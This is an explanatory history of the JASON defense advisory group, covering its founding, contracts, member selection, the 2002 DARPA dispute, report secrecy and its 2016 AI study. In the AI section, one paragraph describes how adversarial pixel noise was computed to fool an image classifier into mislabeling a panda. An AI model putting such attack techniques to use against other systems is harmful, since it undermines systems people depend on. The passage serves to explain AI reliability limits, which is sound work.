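# The JASON advisory group and the fragility of independent scientific advice to defense agencies

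## What JASON is and whom it advises

JASON is a group of scientists, most of them university professors, who advise the United States government on technical questions, chiefly about defense. It began advising the Pentagon in 1960 and later also advised the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments. The members call themselves Jasons. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described a group of 30 to 40 people with top-secret clearances who met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, and answered questions from five to ten agencies. Other counts range from 50 to about 70, probably because some include senior advisers who no longer come every year.

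The agency that requests a study, called its sponsor, pays for the work and owns the report. Finkbeiner estimates that sponsors classify between half and three-quarters of the studies. The questions must be specific and the answers technical, and JASON does not advise on policy. One study that Finkbeiner could report concerned the rail gun, an electrically powered gun that the Army hoped to mount on a tank. The Jasons found that it could outshoot conventional artillery but that nobody could make it small enough, and the Pentagon's research office ended the program.

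### Founding, 1957 to 1960

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, American intelligence flights had confirmed a comfortable lead in nuclear arms. The launch spread fear, which also took hold of the scientific establishment, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). Physicists had a standing in Washington that no other scientists had. They had brought nuclear fission to the president's attention, as Physics Today recounts, and then designed and built the atomic bomb in less than three years.

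One of the physicists who wanted to respond was John Wheeler, a Princeton theorist who had worked on the wartime reactors and the hydrogen bomb. *John Wheeler* (1988), an American Institute of Physics oral-history interview, traces his part in the founding, largely through his letters. In December 1957 he wrote to James Killian, the president's science adviser. The Pentagon was then setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (today's DARPA) to run research across the armed services, and Wheeler argued that the agency needed its own laboratory, as the Atomic Energy Commission had Los Alamos and Livermore. His full proposal, of January 1958, put an "initiation laboratory" for new ideas at the head of several more specialized ones. His Princeton colleagues Eugene Wigner, a physicist, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist and a founder of game theory, backed him.

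Project 137, in the summer of 1958, was a trial run for JASON. Officers and officials briefed about two dozen scientists on Army, Navy and Air Force problems, then left them to think of solutions. Wheeler presented 22 of their proposals to the secretary of defense. The largest came from Nicholas Christofilos, a self-taught Greek-American physicist who wanted to communicate with submerged submarines using extremely long radio waves. The Navy pursued versions of that scheme for decades.

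The proposed laboratory, by then planned as a national defense institute, failed for lack of a director. Wheeler recalled that Killian offered him the post, while other accounts name Herbert York of the Advanced Research Projects Agency. Wheeler agonized over the offer but refused because the war and the hydrogen bomb had already taken him away from physics twice. Marvin "Murph" Goldberger, a younger theorist who had taken part in Project 137, also declined. In AIP's *Interview of David Katcher* (1986), Katcher, who became JASON's first executive secretary, concluded that the best young scientists could not leave their research for two years to join an institution, and might have dried up creatively if they had, so part-time work was the only way to get them.

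Meanwhile, two similar plans were taking shape. Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and a few friends consulted for Convair, the company that built the first American intercontinental missile, and planned to start a private consulting firm, according to the catalogue entry for AIP's *Oral history interview with Kenneth M. Watson* (1986). Marvin Stern, a mathematician at Convair, was bothered that he kept meeting the same advisers on every defense committee, whatever its subject. In AIP's *Interview of Marvin Stern* (1987), he recalled proposing that the government show its problems to bright young academics who had never seen them, give them no direction, and see what they noticed. He admitted that his ulterior motive was to get them hooked on defense work.

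Stern's idea reached the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that supplied civilian analysts to the Pentagon. Its new vice president was Charles Townes, whose research led to the laser. Townes and Stern flew to Los Alamos and persuaded the would-be consultants to work under IDA instead. In December 1959 Townes, Stern, Goldberger, Watson and Keith Brueckner met there and agreed on a permanent summer study, and in January 1960 about 20 physicists held the first gathering. The Pentagon called the venture Project Sunrise, but Goldberger's wife, Mildred, disliked the name and suggested Jason, after the hero of the Greek myth. The name is written in capitals but is not an acronym.

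Finkbeiner writes that JASON created itself, and she told NPR the same in a story that WAMC carried in 2019. The interviews only partly support this. The founders chose one another and ran their own affairs from the start, but senior men at IDA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brokered the arrangement, and the Pentagon paid for it. The interviews are also limited because the speakers were recalling events from almost thirty years earlier. Stern, who happily accepted the title of JASON's inventor, had no memory of the letter in which he proposed it to IDA's president. When the interviewer showed him a copy, he recognized his style but still could not remember writing it.

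### The first members

Goldberger became the first chairman. Most of the founding group were mid-career theoretical physicists, and the early members included Murray Gell-Mann, Steven Weinberg, Sam Treiman and Freeman Dyson. Wheeler, Wigner, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, all veterans of the wartime bomb project, served as senior advisers who could come and go as they liked. According to the publicity for *The Jasons*, Finkbeiner's 2006 history of the group, roughly one hundred people had been members, 11 of them Nobel laureates.

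Theorists suited the Pentagon for practical reasons. They had no laboratory to run and their universities left them free in the summer, so six weeks of their time cost the government little. The questions of the day were also matters of basic physics, such as whether a satellite could detect the heat of a missile launch or how to tell a buried nuclear test from an earthquake. Katcher also thought that the members' common training mattered, since they talked in a shorthand that made it hard for outsiders to join in. Even some experimental physicists were partly outsiders.

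By the early 1970s DARPA's interests had spread to materials and computing, and JASON, after some acrimony, began to admit non-physicists. Biologists joined in the 1990s, when the group ran sessions to teach physicists to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half of the Jasons were physicists. The newer members often had laboratories and students who needed them in July, and Finkbeiner reported that attendance had become the group's biggest worry.

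### Administrators, sponsors and the contract

JASON has never had its own legal or financial apparatus. Three outside organizations have, in turn, handled its payroll, travel, clearances and paperwork.

| Administrator | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | 1960 to the early 1970s | Non-profit body founded in 1956 to supply analysts to the Pentagon |
| SRI (originally the Stanford Research Institute) | Early 1970s to the 1980s | Non-profit contract research institute in California |
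| MITRE | Since the 1980s | Non-profit corporation in Virginia that works for the government |

JASON moved to SRI after the Vietnam War brought protests against its members. The administrator has no say over the science. Katcher, who did this job at IDA for seven years, described it as keeping bureaucracy away from the members and explaining them to a Pentagon that resented their special treatment.

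MITRE mainly operates federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government finances and private organizations run. The sponsoring agency makes a long-term commitment to the center and shares information that it would keep from an ordinary contractor. In return, the center does not compete commercially. FFRDCs employ permanent staff who work on government problems all year, whereas the Jasons have careers elsewhere and advise the government through MITRE.

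In the 1960s JASON's customer was DARPA, for which it studied nuclear test bans and missile defense. In the 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA, the Navy and the new Department of Energy began asking it about pollution from supersonic airliners, early climate models and the waves that submarines leave inside the ocean. According to Finkbeiner's 2011 account, about 60 percent of the work came from three regular customers: the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon's research office. The rest came from a changing set of agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Energy asked about the nuclear stockpile, which its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) manages. JASON has also advised the Census Bureau on conducting future censuses and the Department of Health and Human Services on exchanging electronic health records.

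Many agencies can use this one small group because of how the government buys its time. A single Pentagon office signs an umbrella contract with MITRE, formally called an "indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity" contract. It sets the terms, the period and usually a spending ceiling, but does not order any work. An agency that wants a study then issues a task order, which specifies one piece of work, its price and its deadline. This saves each sponsor from negotiating its own contract. The weakness is that no agency can place an order under the umbrella contract once it ends.

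JASON is not a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that governs most outside groups advising the executive branch. The act requires an agency to file a charter for each committee, balance its membership among points of view, announce its meetings, and open them to the public unless it has legal grounds, such as secrecy, for closing them. A federal official approves the agenda and attends. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own panel of senior advisers, works this way.

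In 2006, the Federation of American Scientists noted that JASON kept its membership list private and its meetings closed. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that an agency "establishes" or "utilizes", and in 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover a scientific panel assembled by a contractor for the Food and Drug Administration. JASON, whose members choose one another and work through a contractor, closely fits the same description, so it does not have to hold public meetings or follow a government-approved agenda. It also has no charter. Until Congress told a Pentagon office to take JASON over, in the defense act for fiscal 2020, the group's official existence depended on a contract that one office could decline to renew.

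### Five parts of independence

Finkbeiner says a trustworthy adviser must be "independent enough to divorce you", meaning free to walk away. JASON exercised that freedom in its dealings with DARPA in 2002. But independence consists of at least five separate arrangements, and JASON is strong in some and weak in others.

JASON's main strength is that its own leadership chooses its members, who stay as long as they like unless that leadership asks them to go. The Pentagon picks most of its other advisers itself, often from the defense industry. Sponsors of the groups most like JASON, such as the Information Science and Technology group that advises DARPA, help select the members and usually replace them after a few years. The National Academy of Sciences does elect its own members, but it prefers unclassified work and can take years over a report. Self-selection can also leave a group with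 few new members. When Stern visited a summer session a few years after the founding, he saw the same people he had started with and wondered where the new ones were.

Sponsors have gained more control over which questions JASON studies. Katcher recalled no task orders in the early 1960s. Members listened to briefings, read, talked to colleagues on the president's science advisory committee, and took up whatever seemed interesting and possibly useful. Under the present contract, a study begins with an agency that is willing to pay for an answer. JASON can still negotiate the wording and turn work down, and in 2011 it had more requests than it could accept, but it gets no task order for a question that no agency wants to ask.

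Access to secret information depends on security clearances, which the government grants after investigating a person's background. A clearance covers secrets up to a given level, and Top Secret is the highest of the three basic levels. The holder must also need the information for the work in hand, and the most sensitive programs are open only to people on separate access lists. Russell Hemley, JASON's chairman until 2019, told NPR that the members' clearances let them work on any problem. But Stern recalled that Goldberger, then chairman, once stormed into Stern's Pentagon office to protest against a worthless scientific experiment on a satellite. Goldberger was right about the science, but the experiment was a cover for a secret program that nobody had told him about.

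The sponsor owns each JASON report and has almost complete control over whether anyone else may read it, so outsiders see a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of what JASON writes. The group does not formally track what happens to its advice, so, as Finkbeiner notes, members are speculating when they say they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked.

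JASON has no endowment or core grant. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, who was about to become chairman, described its budget as the sum of the studies in progress. For 2002 the Nautilus Institute, a security research organization, put the budget at $1.5 million a year from the Department of Defense and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies. The Pentagon supplied only 40 percent of the money, but the other 60 percent also had to pass through its contract, so DARPA could threaten all of JASON's income that year when it demanded a say over new members. Having several customers gave JASON little protection because they all paid through one office. They still did in 2019, when the Pentagon ended the contract and, as POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts, Congress stepped in.

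## How members are chosen, and the 2002 break with DARPA

The 2002 dispute was about who could admit new members to JASON. Scientists cannot apply to join. A steering committee with a chair and a vice chair runs the group and decides who belongs to it, according to SNAC's archival record *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. Finkbeiner describes this management as self-appointed, so a few Jasons choose both their own successors and all new members.

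### Admission

Shortly before becoming chairman in 2011, Joyce planned to choose new members by first identifying the expertise the group lacked. He would summarize each member's knowledge in a few keywords, then ask the regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. Sponsors could thus influence which fields JASON covered, but the committee would still choose the members.

The committee then judges the candidate. Jasons told Puzzanghera, for *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (San Jose Mercury News, 2002), that a new member needed significant research accomplishments, a tenured professorship at a research university and a willingness to give up a large part of every summer. Roy Schwitters, a University of Texas physicist who later chaired the group, said in *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) that members must also be able to get security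 clearances.

The government controls only one step in choosing members, the security clearance. It can keep a scientist out of JASON's secret work by refusing a clearance, but it cannot appoint members.

Most members have met the tenure rule, but there have been exceptions. Richard Garwin, one of the best-known Jasons, spent four decades at IBM. Besides the Nobel laureates, Finkbeiner counted 43 members of the National Academy of Sciences, eight winners of MacArthur awards and one Fields medalist in mathematics among past and present Jasons. These honors reward research rather than skill at giving advice. Government sponsors told her that the Jasons were often arrogant and naive, but also smart and reliably objective.

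Members become senior advisers at 65 and take a less active role, which makes room for younger ones, but turnover is slow. In 2011, Joyce had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median. He thought it took that long to learn "who's on the chess board and how things are done". Finkbeiner considers this longevity one reason sponsors keep coming back, because it provides a kind of corporate memory.

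### Why a job elsewhere matters

The tenure rule selects for independence as well as quality. A professor's salary comes from the university, so a sponsor that dislikes a report can stop ordering studies but cannot dismiss the people who wrote it. In 2004 JASON paid its members $850 a day, or about $25,000 for six working weeks. The money was useful to American professors, whose universities often pay them for only nine months of the year. But according to Finkbeiner, they could have earned ten times as much by consulting for industry. A Jason who resigned in protest would lose a summer's work with friends and some extra income.

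Sponsors described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical case in which this matters. An agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work, and he asks his own science advisory board for help. The board is reluctant to end the project and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is only being polite, so he turns to JASON, a step one sponsor compared to "throwing raw meat to a lion". The sponsors would not give her real examples, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

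The protection is probably weaker for some members than for others. A theorist needs little beyond a salary, but a biologist with a laboratory needs research grants, and some of the agencies that consult JASON also fund university research. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, said in DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, a pair of interviews filmed in 2007 and 2009, that the agency might stop a university program that was not making progress toward its goal. Nobody is known to have used grants to put pressure on a Jason. Still, as JASON replaced theorists with scientists who run laboratories, more of its members came to depend on grants that a sponsor could cut.

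Tenure also protects only the individuals. No Jason's living depended on DARPA in 2002, but JASON's own existence did.

### A changing membership

JASON's first members were all male physicists. By the end of the 1980s the group also included computer scientists, mathematicians, astronomers, engineers and oceanographers. Physicists were still the majority in 2002, when the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* counted 19 biologists, chemists, engineers, computer experts and other non-physicists among some 50 members. Physicists made up about half of the group in 2011 and again in 2019.

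JASON admitted women even more slowly. It invited its first woman, the astronomer Claire Max, in 1983, more than two decades after its founding. Women were about 10 percent of the members in 2002, and Finkbeiner gave the same figure in 2011. The scarcity of women in physics explains some of the imbalance, but by 2002 about two-fifths of the Jasons came from other fields. Recruitment then changed quickly, and nine of the 23 scientists who joined from 2010 onward were women.

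### DARPA's three candidates

Tether took over DARPA in June 2001. He recalled that Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, wanted the agency to be what it had been 20 years earlier. Tether found its offices operating as "separate fiefdoms" and moved control of their money to his own office, and some of their directors left. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist and a JASON member since 1965, wrote in a review of Finkbeiner's 2006 history that new heads of DARPA generally resented JASON's independence, but that each had decided, after some experience, that the group was worth the nuisance. Tether confronted JASON within months of arriving.

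Late in 2001, DARPA told JASON to admit three people. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet-related company and one from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. Jasons who spoke to reporters would not name them. After several discussions, the members concluded that none of the three met the group's standards. Finkbeiner recounts that DARPA then threatened to cut off the group's money. Schwitters called the demand "take it or leave". JASON refused, and early in 2002 DARPA cancelled the group's $1.5 million contract.

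Outsiders cannot check whether the candidates fell short, because their names never became public. The tenure rule alone would have excluded the executives unless JASON made an exception. The engineer's case is less clear. Panofsky described the candidates as two nonacademics and one academic, which suggests the engineer held a university post and that JASON rejected him or her because of research record or availability.

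Tether declined to comment on the dispute. Jan Walker, a DARPA spokeswoman, refused to discuss whether he had tried to force members on the group, but she gave Puzzanghera a reason for ending the contract. She said the Jasons had been very valuable in the Cold War, when they worked on physics problems such as detecting submarines, but had chosen to stay focused on physics as technology development moved toward information technology.

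Schwitters called this "nonsense". Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist and Jason, pointed out that nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates outside physics, in fields including computer science, biology and chemical engineering. The group had also written ten reports on biological subjects between 1997 and 2001.

Several Jasons told Physics Today that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. Block blamed "political influence", and congressional staff members said this view was widely shared on Capitol Hill. Puzzanghera noted that some of JASON's findings were at odds with the Bush administration on whether a national missile defense was feasible and whether the United States might need to resume nuclear testing.

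These suspicions came from the group's members and sympathizers and do not establish a political motive. Tether's treatment of his own office directors supports a simpler explanation, that he wanted to control whatever DARPA paid for. But DARPA's demand also undermines Walker's account. If the agency had only wanted more knowledge of computing, it could have named the field and let JASON find the people. Instead, it insisted on three particular people and dropped JASON when it could not have them.

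### The settlement

On 26 March 2002, Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the leaders of the House committees that oversee and fund the Pentagon. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reproduces his letter. He argued that choosing its own members kept JASON's decisions free of any obligation to the Department of Defense, and that letting the department choose them would compromise the group's objectivity. He asked for a decision by 1 April so that JASON could hold its spring meeting, where it sets its summer agenda. Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman and the provost of Caltech, planned to hold the meeting even without a contract.

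John Marburger, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also defended the group, telling Puzzanghera that the government would always want such scientists available to advise it. His support makes it less likely that the White House as a whole wanted to be rid of JASON, even if some officials did.

The money came from inside the Pentagon. Finkbeiner writes that after many phone calls and e-mails, the office of the secretary of defense sent a note to the research and engineering office directly above DARPA, asking it to "see if it makes sense to retain" JASON, and that office decided it did. Panofsky noted that Finkbeiner's book does not explain how officials reached the settlement, so it is unclear how much Holt's letter contributed.

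Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering signed a $3.3 million contract for JASON on 10 May 2002. The contract ran only to the end of the year, and MITRE continued to administer it. Koonin had expected the new sponsor itself to contribute somewhat less than DARPA's $1.5 million, so the total probably included money from other agencies. JASON had about 15 studies planned, beginning with aerospace and fuel-cell problems for its new sponsor, and it met in La Jolla in mid-June as usual.

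JASON kept its right to choose its members, but the dispute delayed its work. This was less than a year after the attacks of September 11, and Koonin said that some of the delayed projects were relevant to counterterrorism. According to the Nautilus Institute, the rift alienated many Jasons, who feared that the Pentagon's hostility would deter other scientists from advising it.

The office that rescued JASON by taking it over in 2002 was probably the main force behind ending its umbrella contract in 2019, according to reporting by Science that POGO cites.

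### The case for and against self-selection

DARPA's complaint had some merit. Block's ten biology reports are good evidence against the charge that JASON was stuck in the Cold War, but not against the narrower charge that it had neglected information technology. He listed computer science among the members' fields but did not say how many members were computer scientists. The tenure rule also excluded most people at the companies then building the commercial internet. A later commentary in Defense News went further, claiming that companies such as Palantir and SpaceX, together with the Pentagon's own innovation offices, could supply brainpower comparable to JASON's.

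The same commentary conceded that some of these organizations have corporate interests. Those interests are a serious problem for a body that often has to tell an agency that a technology will not work. An executive from a computer firm might have to judge products that the firm or its rivals hoped to sell to the Pentagon. A professor may also have commercial ties, but does not usually depend on them for a salary.

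After the break, JASON continued to add biologists, computer scientists and statisticians, and by 2011 its studies included cybersecurity and defenses against improvised explosive devices. It did this without letting a sponsor choose members, which suggests that DARPA's remedy was unnecessary. But the recruitment also suggests that JASON had gaps in expertise, which it filled slowly. Physicists' share of the membership fell by only about ten percentage points between 2002 and 2011.

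Tether was used to much faster turnover. He said that about a quarter of DARPA's people left every year, so a director who wanted a new direction could hire replacements to pursue it, and he considered this the secret of the agency's success. But he was talking about the managers who start research programs, not about outside advisers. Long experience is more useful than turnover among advisers who review the same nuclear weapons year after year.

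The main argument for self-selection is that it prevents a sponsor from filling the panel with people who will agree with it. FAS's *Jason Abides* (December 2020) made this point by contrasting JASON with the Defense Business Board, whose members the Pentagon appoints. Three newcomers could not have outvoted some 40 or 50 Jasons in 2002. But if DARPA had succeeded in adding them, it could have demanded more places the next year, and readers of JASON reports would have had to wonder which authors owed their seats to the sponsor.

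Self-selection does not protect the group from its own shared assumptions. Panofsky believed that most Jasons, like most of their university colleagues, were "for arms control at heart". He added that the military knew this and valued their objectivity anyway, though he had been a Jason for four decades and was hardly neutral. Members' views do vary, and two former chairmen, Koonin and William Happer, have publicly disputed mainstream views on climate change. Even so, professors who recruit other professors are likely to reproduce the outlook of their universities. Another scientist with a clearance can find an error in JASON's equations much more easily than a question its members didn't think to ask.

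Joyce's keywords would have resolved much of the 2002 dispute, since DARPA could have asked for computing expertise and left JASON to find it. The keywords could not help a sponsor whose subject the Jasons did not want to cover. Agencies trying to understand insurgents and terrorists sometimes asked for social-science studies, and Joyce intended to tell those agencies that the Jasons did not think they could do such work usefully.

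## How a study is commissioned, carried out and released

Joyce planned to turn away social-science questions, and refusing questions is one of JASON's few powers over its own agenda. JASON bargains with agencies on a yearly schedule.

### From spring to autumn

Agencies bring problems to JASON before the summer, and members refine them at a spring meeting. MIT AeroAstro's *JASON Meeting, DoD JASON Group* (2024) lists a meeting on 19 April, which fits this schedule. Members mostly narrow the problems, because an agency may arrive with a general worry and the Jasons need a question that a small team can answer in a few weeks with physics, statistics or computer science.

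At this point JASON can refuse the question, and the agency can decline to fund the version JASON is willing to take. Once they agree, the agency opens a task order. An official told Aftergood (2019), a government secrecy specialist at FAS, that these orders are "essentially mini-contracts" (*Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The 2002 contract averaged roughly $220,000 for each of its 15 or so planned studies.

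JASON usually gets no classified briefings on a subject without a task order, because its members have no official need for the information. Members can raise a subject with an agency or write about the unclassified parts of it in a private capacity, and Congress has sometimes told an agency to commission a study. But an agency that holds all the information about a troubled program can usually avoid JASON's scrutiny by not requesting a study.

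In the summer session, members meet and write their reports in one secure building in La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The building must remain available all year because JASON stores equipment and classified papers there, although the group works intensively only from May through August. JASON's internal charter sets the city, and moving requires a vote of the members. The government does not control this charter, which is not the kind that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires. Members start arranging their summer housing in February, so a contract dispute in late winter can disrupt the session even if the money arrives in time.

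Each study begins with briefings from the sponsor and outside specialists. The Jasons working on it then do their calculations and write a draft, which other Jasons criticize. The sponsor has the report by 1 October, the start of the federal fiscal year. Few other bodies of comparable standing work so fast. But the critics belong to the same small group as the authors, and often to the same disciplines. The National Academies send their drafts to outside reviewers, who are more likely to challenge an assumption that a whole panel shares.

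In 2019 members reportedly earned $1,200 a day, or about $36,000 for a full six weeks. The rate had risen by about 40 percent since 2004, slightly faster than consumer prices.

### Who owns the report

The report belongs to the sponsor, which may publish it, withhold it or ignore its advice, and need not explain its choice. Finkbeiner estimated that at least half of the studies are classified. Agencies also withhold some unclassified reports, so by that estimate the public can read fewer than half.

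Sponsor ownership of the reports encourages candor. Officials who suspect that a favored program will fail are more likely to ask for an honest assessment if they know that the answer will not be in the newspapers the next week, and the Jasons can write bluntly without worrying about how a paragraph will sound at a congressional hearing. But the official who requested the assessment can also hide it from the people who would act on it. An agency can also describe a secret report selectively, and the Jasons, who may not discuss classified work, have little chance to correct the account. Sponsor ownership also led to the dispute over the withheld plutonium summary of 2026.

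Agencies sometimes withhold unclassified reports too. In 2016 JASON completed an unclassified study for the Department of Agriculture (USDA), *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. Aftergood requested a copy on 24 August 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release their records unless an exemption applies. Seven months later, USDA (2019) replied that it had found the 133-page report and would withhold all of it.

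The department relied on Exemption 5, which covers memorandums and letters between or within agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. One privilege within this exemption protects internal deliberation so that officials can argue freely before they decide. To qualify, a record must be "pre-decisional", meaning that it was written before the agency adopted a policy, and deliberative, meaning that it contains opinions, recommendations or discussion of a legal or policy matter.

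JASON is not part of the Department of Agriculture, and the department described its members as "private sector individuals". The department relied on a doctrine that lawyers call the consultant corollary, which lets an agency treat a document as internal if it solicited the document from outside consultants for its own deliberations. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2001, when it refused to apply it to Indian tribes that were advising the Interior Department about water they themselves claimed. Unlike ordinary consultants, who advise only on the agency's behalf, the tribes had interests of their own. JASON's independence therefore makes its reports easier to withhold from the public, because advisers with no stake in the outcome fit the exemption for internal documents better than advisers who have one.

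JASON does not have to hold open meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, partly because the government did not establish it. Yet agencies can withhold its reports under FOIA as internal government documents, because the government asked for them.

USDA's case for withholding the whole report was weak. The department argued that disclosure would inhibit frank exchange "between agency personnel", though the Jasons were not agency personnel, and that it might confuse the public about the department's policy. But courts generally expect agencies to release factual material that they can separate from advice, and a 133-page technical study probably contains a good deal of it. Since 2016 the law has also required an agency to foresee some specific harm from disclosure before it uses an exemption, but the harms described in the letter to Aftergood could follow from releasing almost any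 consultant's report.

The department had a better argument that it did not make. Traders and farmers follow its official crop estimates closely, and a critical report on how they are made might have damaged confidence in the estimates. That would justify some care over timing, but it also shows why outsiders had a legitimate interest in the report.

The share of farmers who answered the department's surveys for its main crop reports fell from at least 80 percent in 1992 to between 50 and 55 percent at the time of the JASON study. By July 2026 the average was about 30 percent, according to figures from the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, in DTN's *USDA Plans NASS Modernization* (2026). She promised a plan to modernize the department's statistics service, and in September she gave farmers more details at a trade show, as DTN's *USDA Moves to Overhaul Crop Reports* (2026) recounts. The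 title of JASON's study suggests that it dealt with the same problem of how to measure crops better. Aftergood's appeal was pending in April 2019. If the department still treats the report as part of an unfinished decision, it has been deliberating for ten years.

### The 2016 study of artificial intelligence

One study that the Pentagon released shows the whole process, from commission to release. In the summer of 2016, JASON examined artificial intelligence (AI) for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had rescued the group in 2002. Its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (JSR-16-Task-003), is dated January 2017. Most AI at the time did a single task, such as recognizing faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can.

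The sponsor made its opinion clear in the statement of work, which sets out what the agency wants from a task order. It wrote that robots worked well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the uncertain ones that mattered to the military, and that to fix this "we must develop the science base" for general intelligence. It then asked four questions, which JASON answered briefly in an appendix.

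| What the Pentagon asked | What JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Do the breakthroughs exist that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way? | Generally no. Progress was enormous but advanced one domain at a time. |
| Can machines reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain, open settings? | In some partly known settings, such as city driving, but not through elements of general intelligence. |
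| Do scientists understand human social cognition well enough to design systems that earn users' trust? Could such systems represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust. Considerable potential on goals and plans, if engineers can solve the reliability problems. |
| Can people trust AI agents, and verify that they will do what people want? | Methods for verifying them were immature, and the Pentagon could help to develop them. |

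The study began with 17 briefings, on 27 and 28 June and 6 July. Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary whose office sponsored the study, spoke first. He presented AI as central to the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to stay ahead of rival powers through new technology, as the United States had done with nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons. Seven briefers worked for the government, nine for universities and one, Peter Norvig, for Google. The last to speak was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was already warning publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

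David Han, the official who ran the study for the sponsor, arranged these briefings. That gave him some influence over what the Jasons heard, though he does not seem to have used it to exclude dissent. The study's scope limited them more. They looked only at unclassified basic research, and nobody briefed them on weapons or other systems the Pentagon was developing, so they based what they wrote about AI in lethal systems on the general properties of the technology.

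### What JASON found about reliability

Most of the report concerns deep learning, the method behind the recent advances. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit calculates z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where x₁ to xₙ are its inputs, w₁ to wₙ are adjustable numbers called weights, and b is a constant. It then passes z through a non-linear function, commonly one that returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

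Training begins with random weights. The computer compares the network's answer for a known example with the correct answer and measures the error, E. It then works out how E would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error: δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many passes through the examples, the network can usually handle inputs that were not among them.

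The Pentagon needs more than a network that usually works. It also needs reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and similar qualities, which JASON grouped under the engineers' nickname "ilities." The Jasons thought that deep learning was weak on all of them and might remain so because of how it works. Engineers can write and test the program code like any other software, but the weights, which may number in the billions, are the problem. Their values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processes that data, and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree in rare cases, and no one can work out in advance how either will respond to every possible input.

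Norvig's briefing supplied some of the pictures for this argument. In the most striking example, from work by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, an animal-recognition network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then used the same kind of calculation as in training, but held the weights fixed and worked out how to change the pixels to push the network toward a wrong answer. The result looked like random noise. When they added it to the photograph at a strength of 0.007, people still saw a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The Jasons concluded that a network with millions of dimensions will always have pockets of such errors, which a photo-sharing company might tolerate but a weapons program probably could not.

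The Jasons also assessed AI using a scheme that the computer scientist Mary Shaw had proposed in 1990. In it, a technical field begins as a craft, becomes a commercial practice that relies on trial and error, and turns into professional engineering only when a science supports it. The Jasons put deep learning early in the commercial stage. They advised the Pentagon to fund a discipline of AI engineering, to put neural networks inside larger systems whose other parts could supervise them, and to test beyond the expected conditions to find unexpected failures. They also warned that most AI models need periodic retraining, and that the Pentagon's purchasing rules would have to allow for it.

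They were less careful about self-driving cars. In the summary they wrote that policy limited these vehicles more than technology did. In a later chapter they wrote that, after millions of hours of testing, performance was only now becoming acceptable in benign environments, and that military ground vehicles would need at least another decade of hard work. The later chapter was nearer the truth, since companies have spent the years since then working on unusual road situations. The internal critics missed the contradiction, and also a broken cross-reference in the list of findings, which still appears as an automatic error message in the public version. These mistakes happened partly because part-time authors did the work in only three months.

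JASON's judgment on reliability has held up well. New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research group, argued in March that general-purpose machine-learning models still could not meet the standard for safety-critical uses, where failure would harm people or the environment. It listed problems much like those JASON had identified, including reliability, human understanding of the system and the ability to intervene in its internal workings. This is one institute's opinion, and models have improved so much since 2016 that they now do valuable work in many fields where JASON would have expected too many mistakes. But developers still cannot derive a model's behavior from its weights or guarantee its behavior outside test conditions, a gap that JASON had identified as the main obstacle to using AI in weapons.

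### What JASON said about general intelligence and existential risk

The Jasons contradicted their sponsor on artificial general intelligence (AGI), recommending that the Pentagon keep its AGI funding modest and spend more on AI that assists people. They noted that no element of the Third Offset Strategy depended on AGI. They also criticized the department's use of "autonomous", which can mean either having a will of one's own or following complex rules in response to sensors. They thought the phrase "autonomous weapons" led the public to confuse the two. One of their examples was a South Korean robot sentry that could demand a password and shoot anyone who gave the wrong one. In their view, this was not even a small step toward a machine that sets its own goals.

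An adviser who wanted more work from the sponsoring office had reason to judge its subject more favorably. The Pentagon nevertheless cleared the report for public release, and FAS (2017) publicized it in its secrecy newsletter.

The Jasons based their skepticism on the history of the field. In 1997, when an IBM computer beat the world chess champion, a New York Times article predicted that a machine's victory over a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat a human champion in 2016, but it combined neural networks with a massive search through possible moves, and it could only play Go. The Jasons expected special-purpose methods to keep solving tasks that seemed to need general intelligence, and they expected each success to be little evidence of progress toward AGI.

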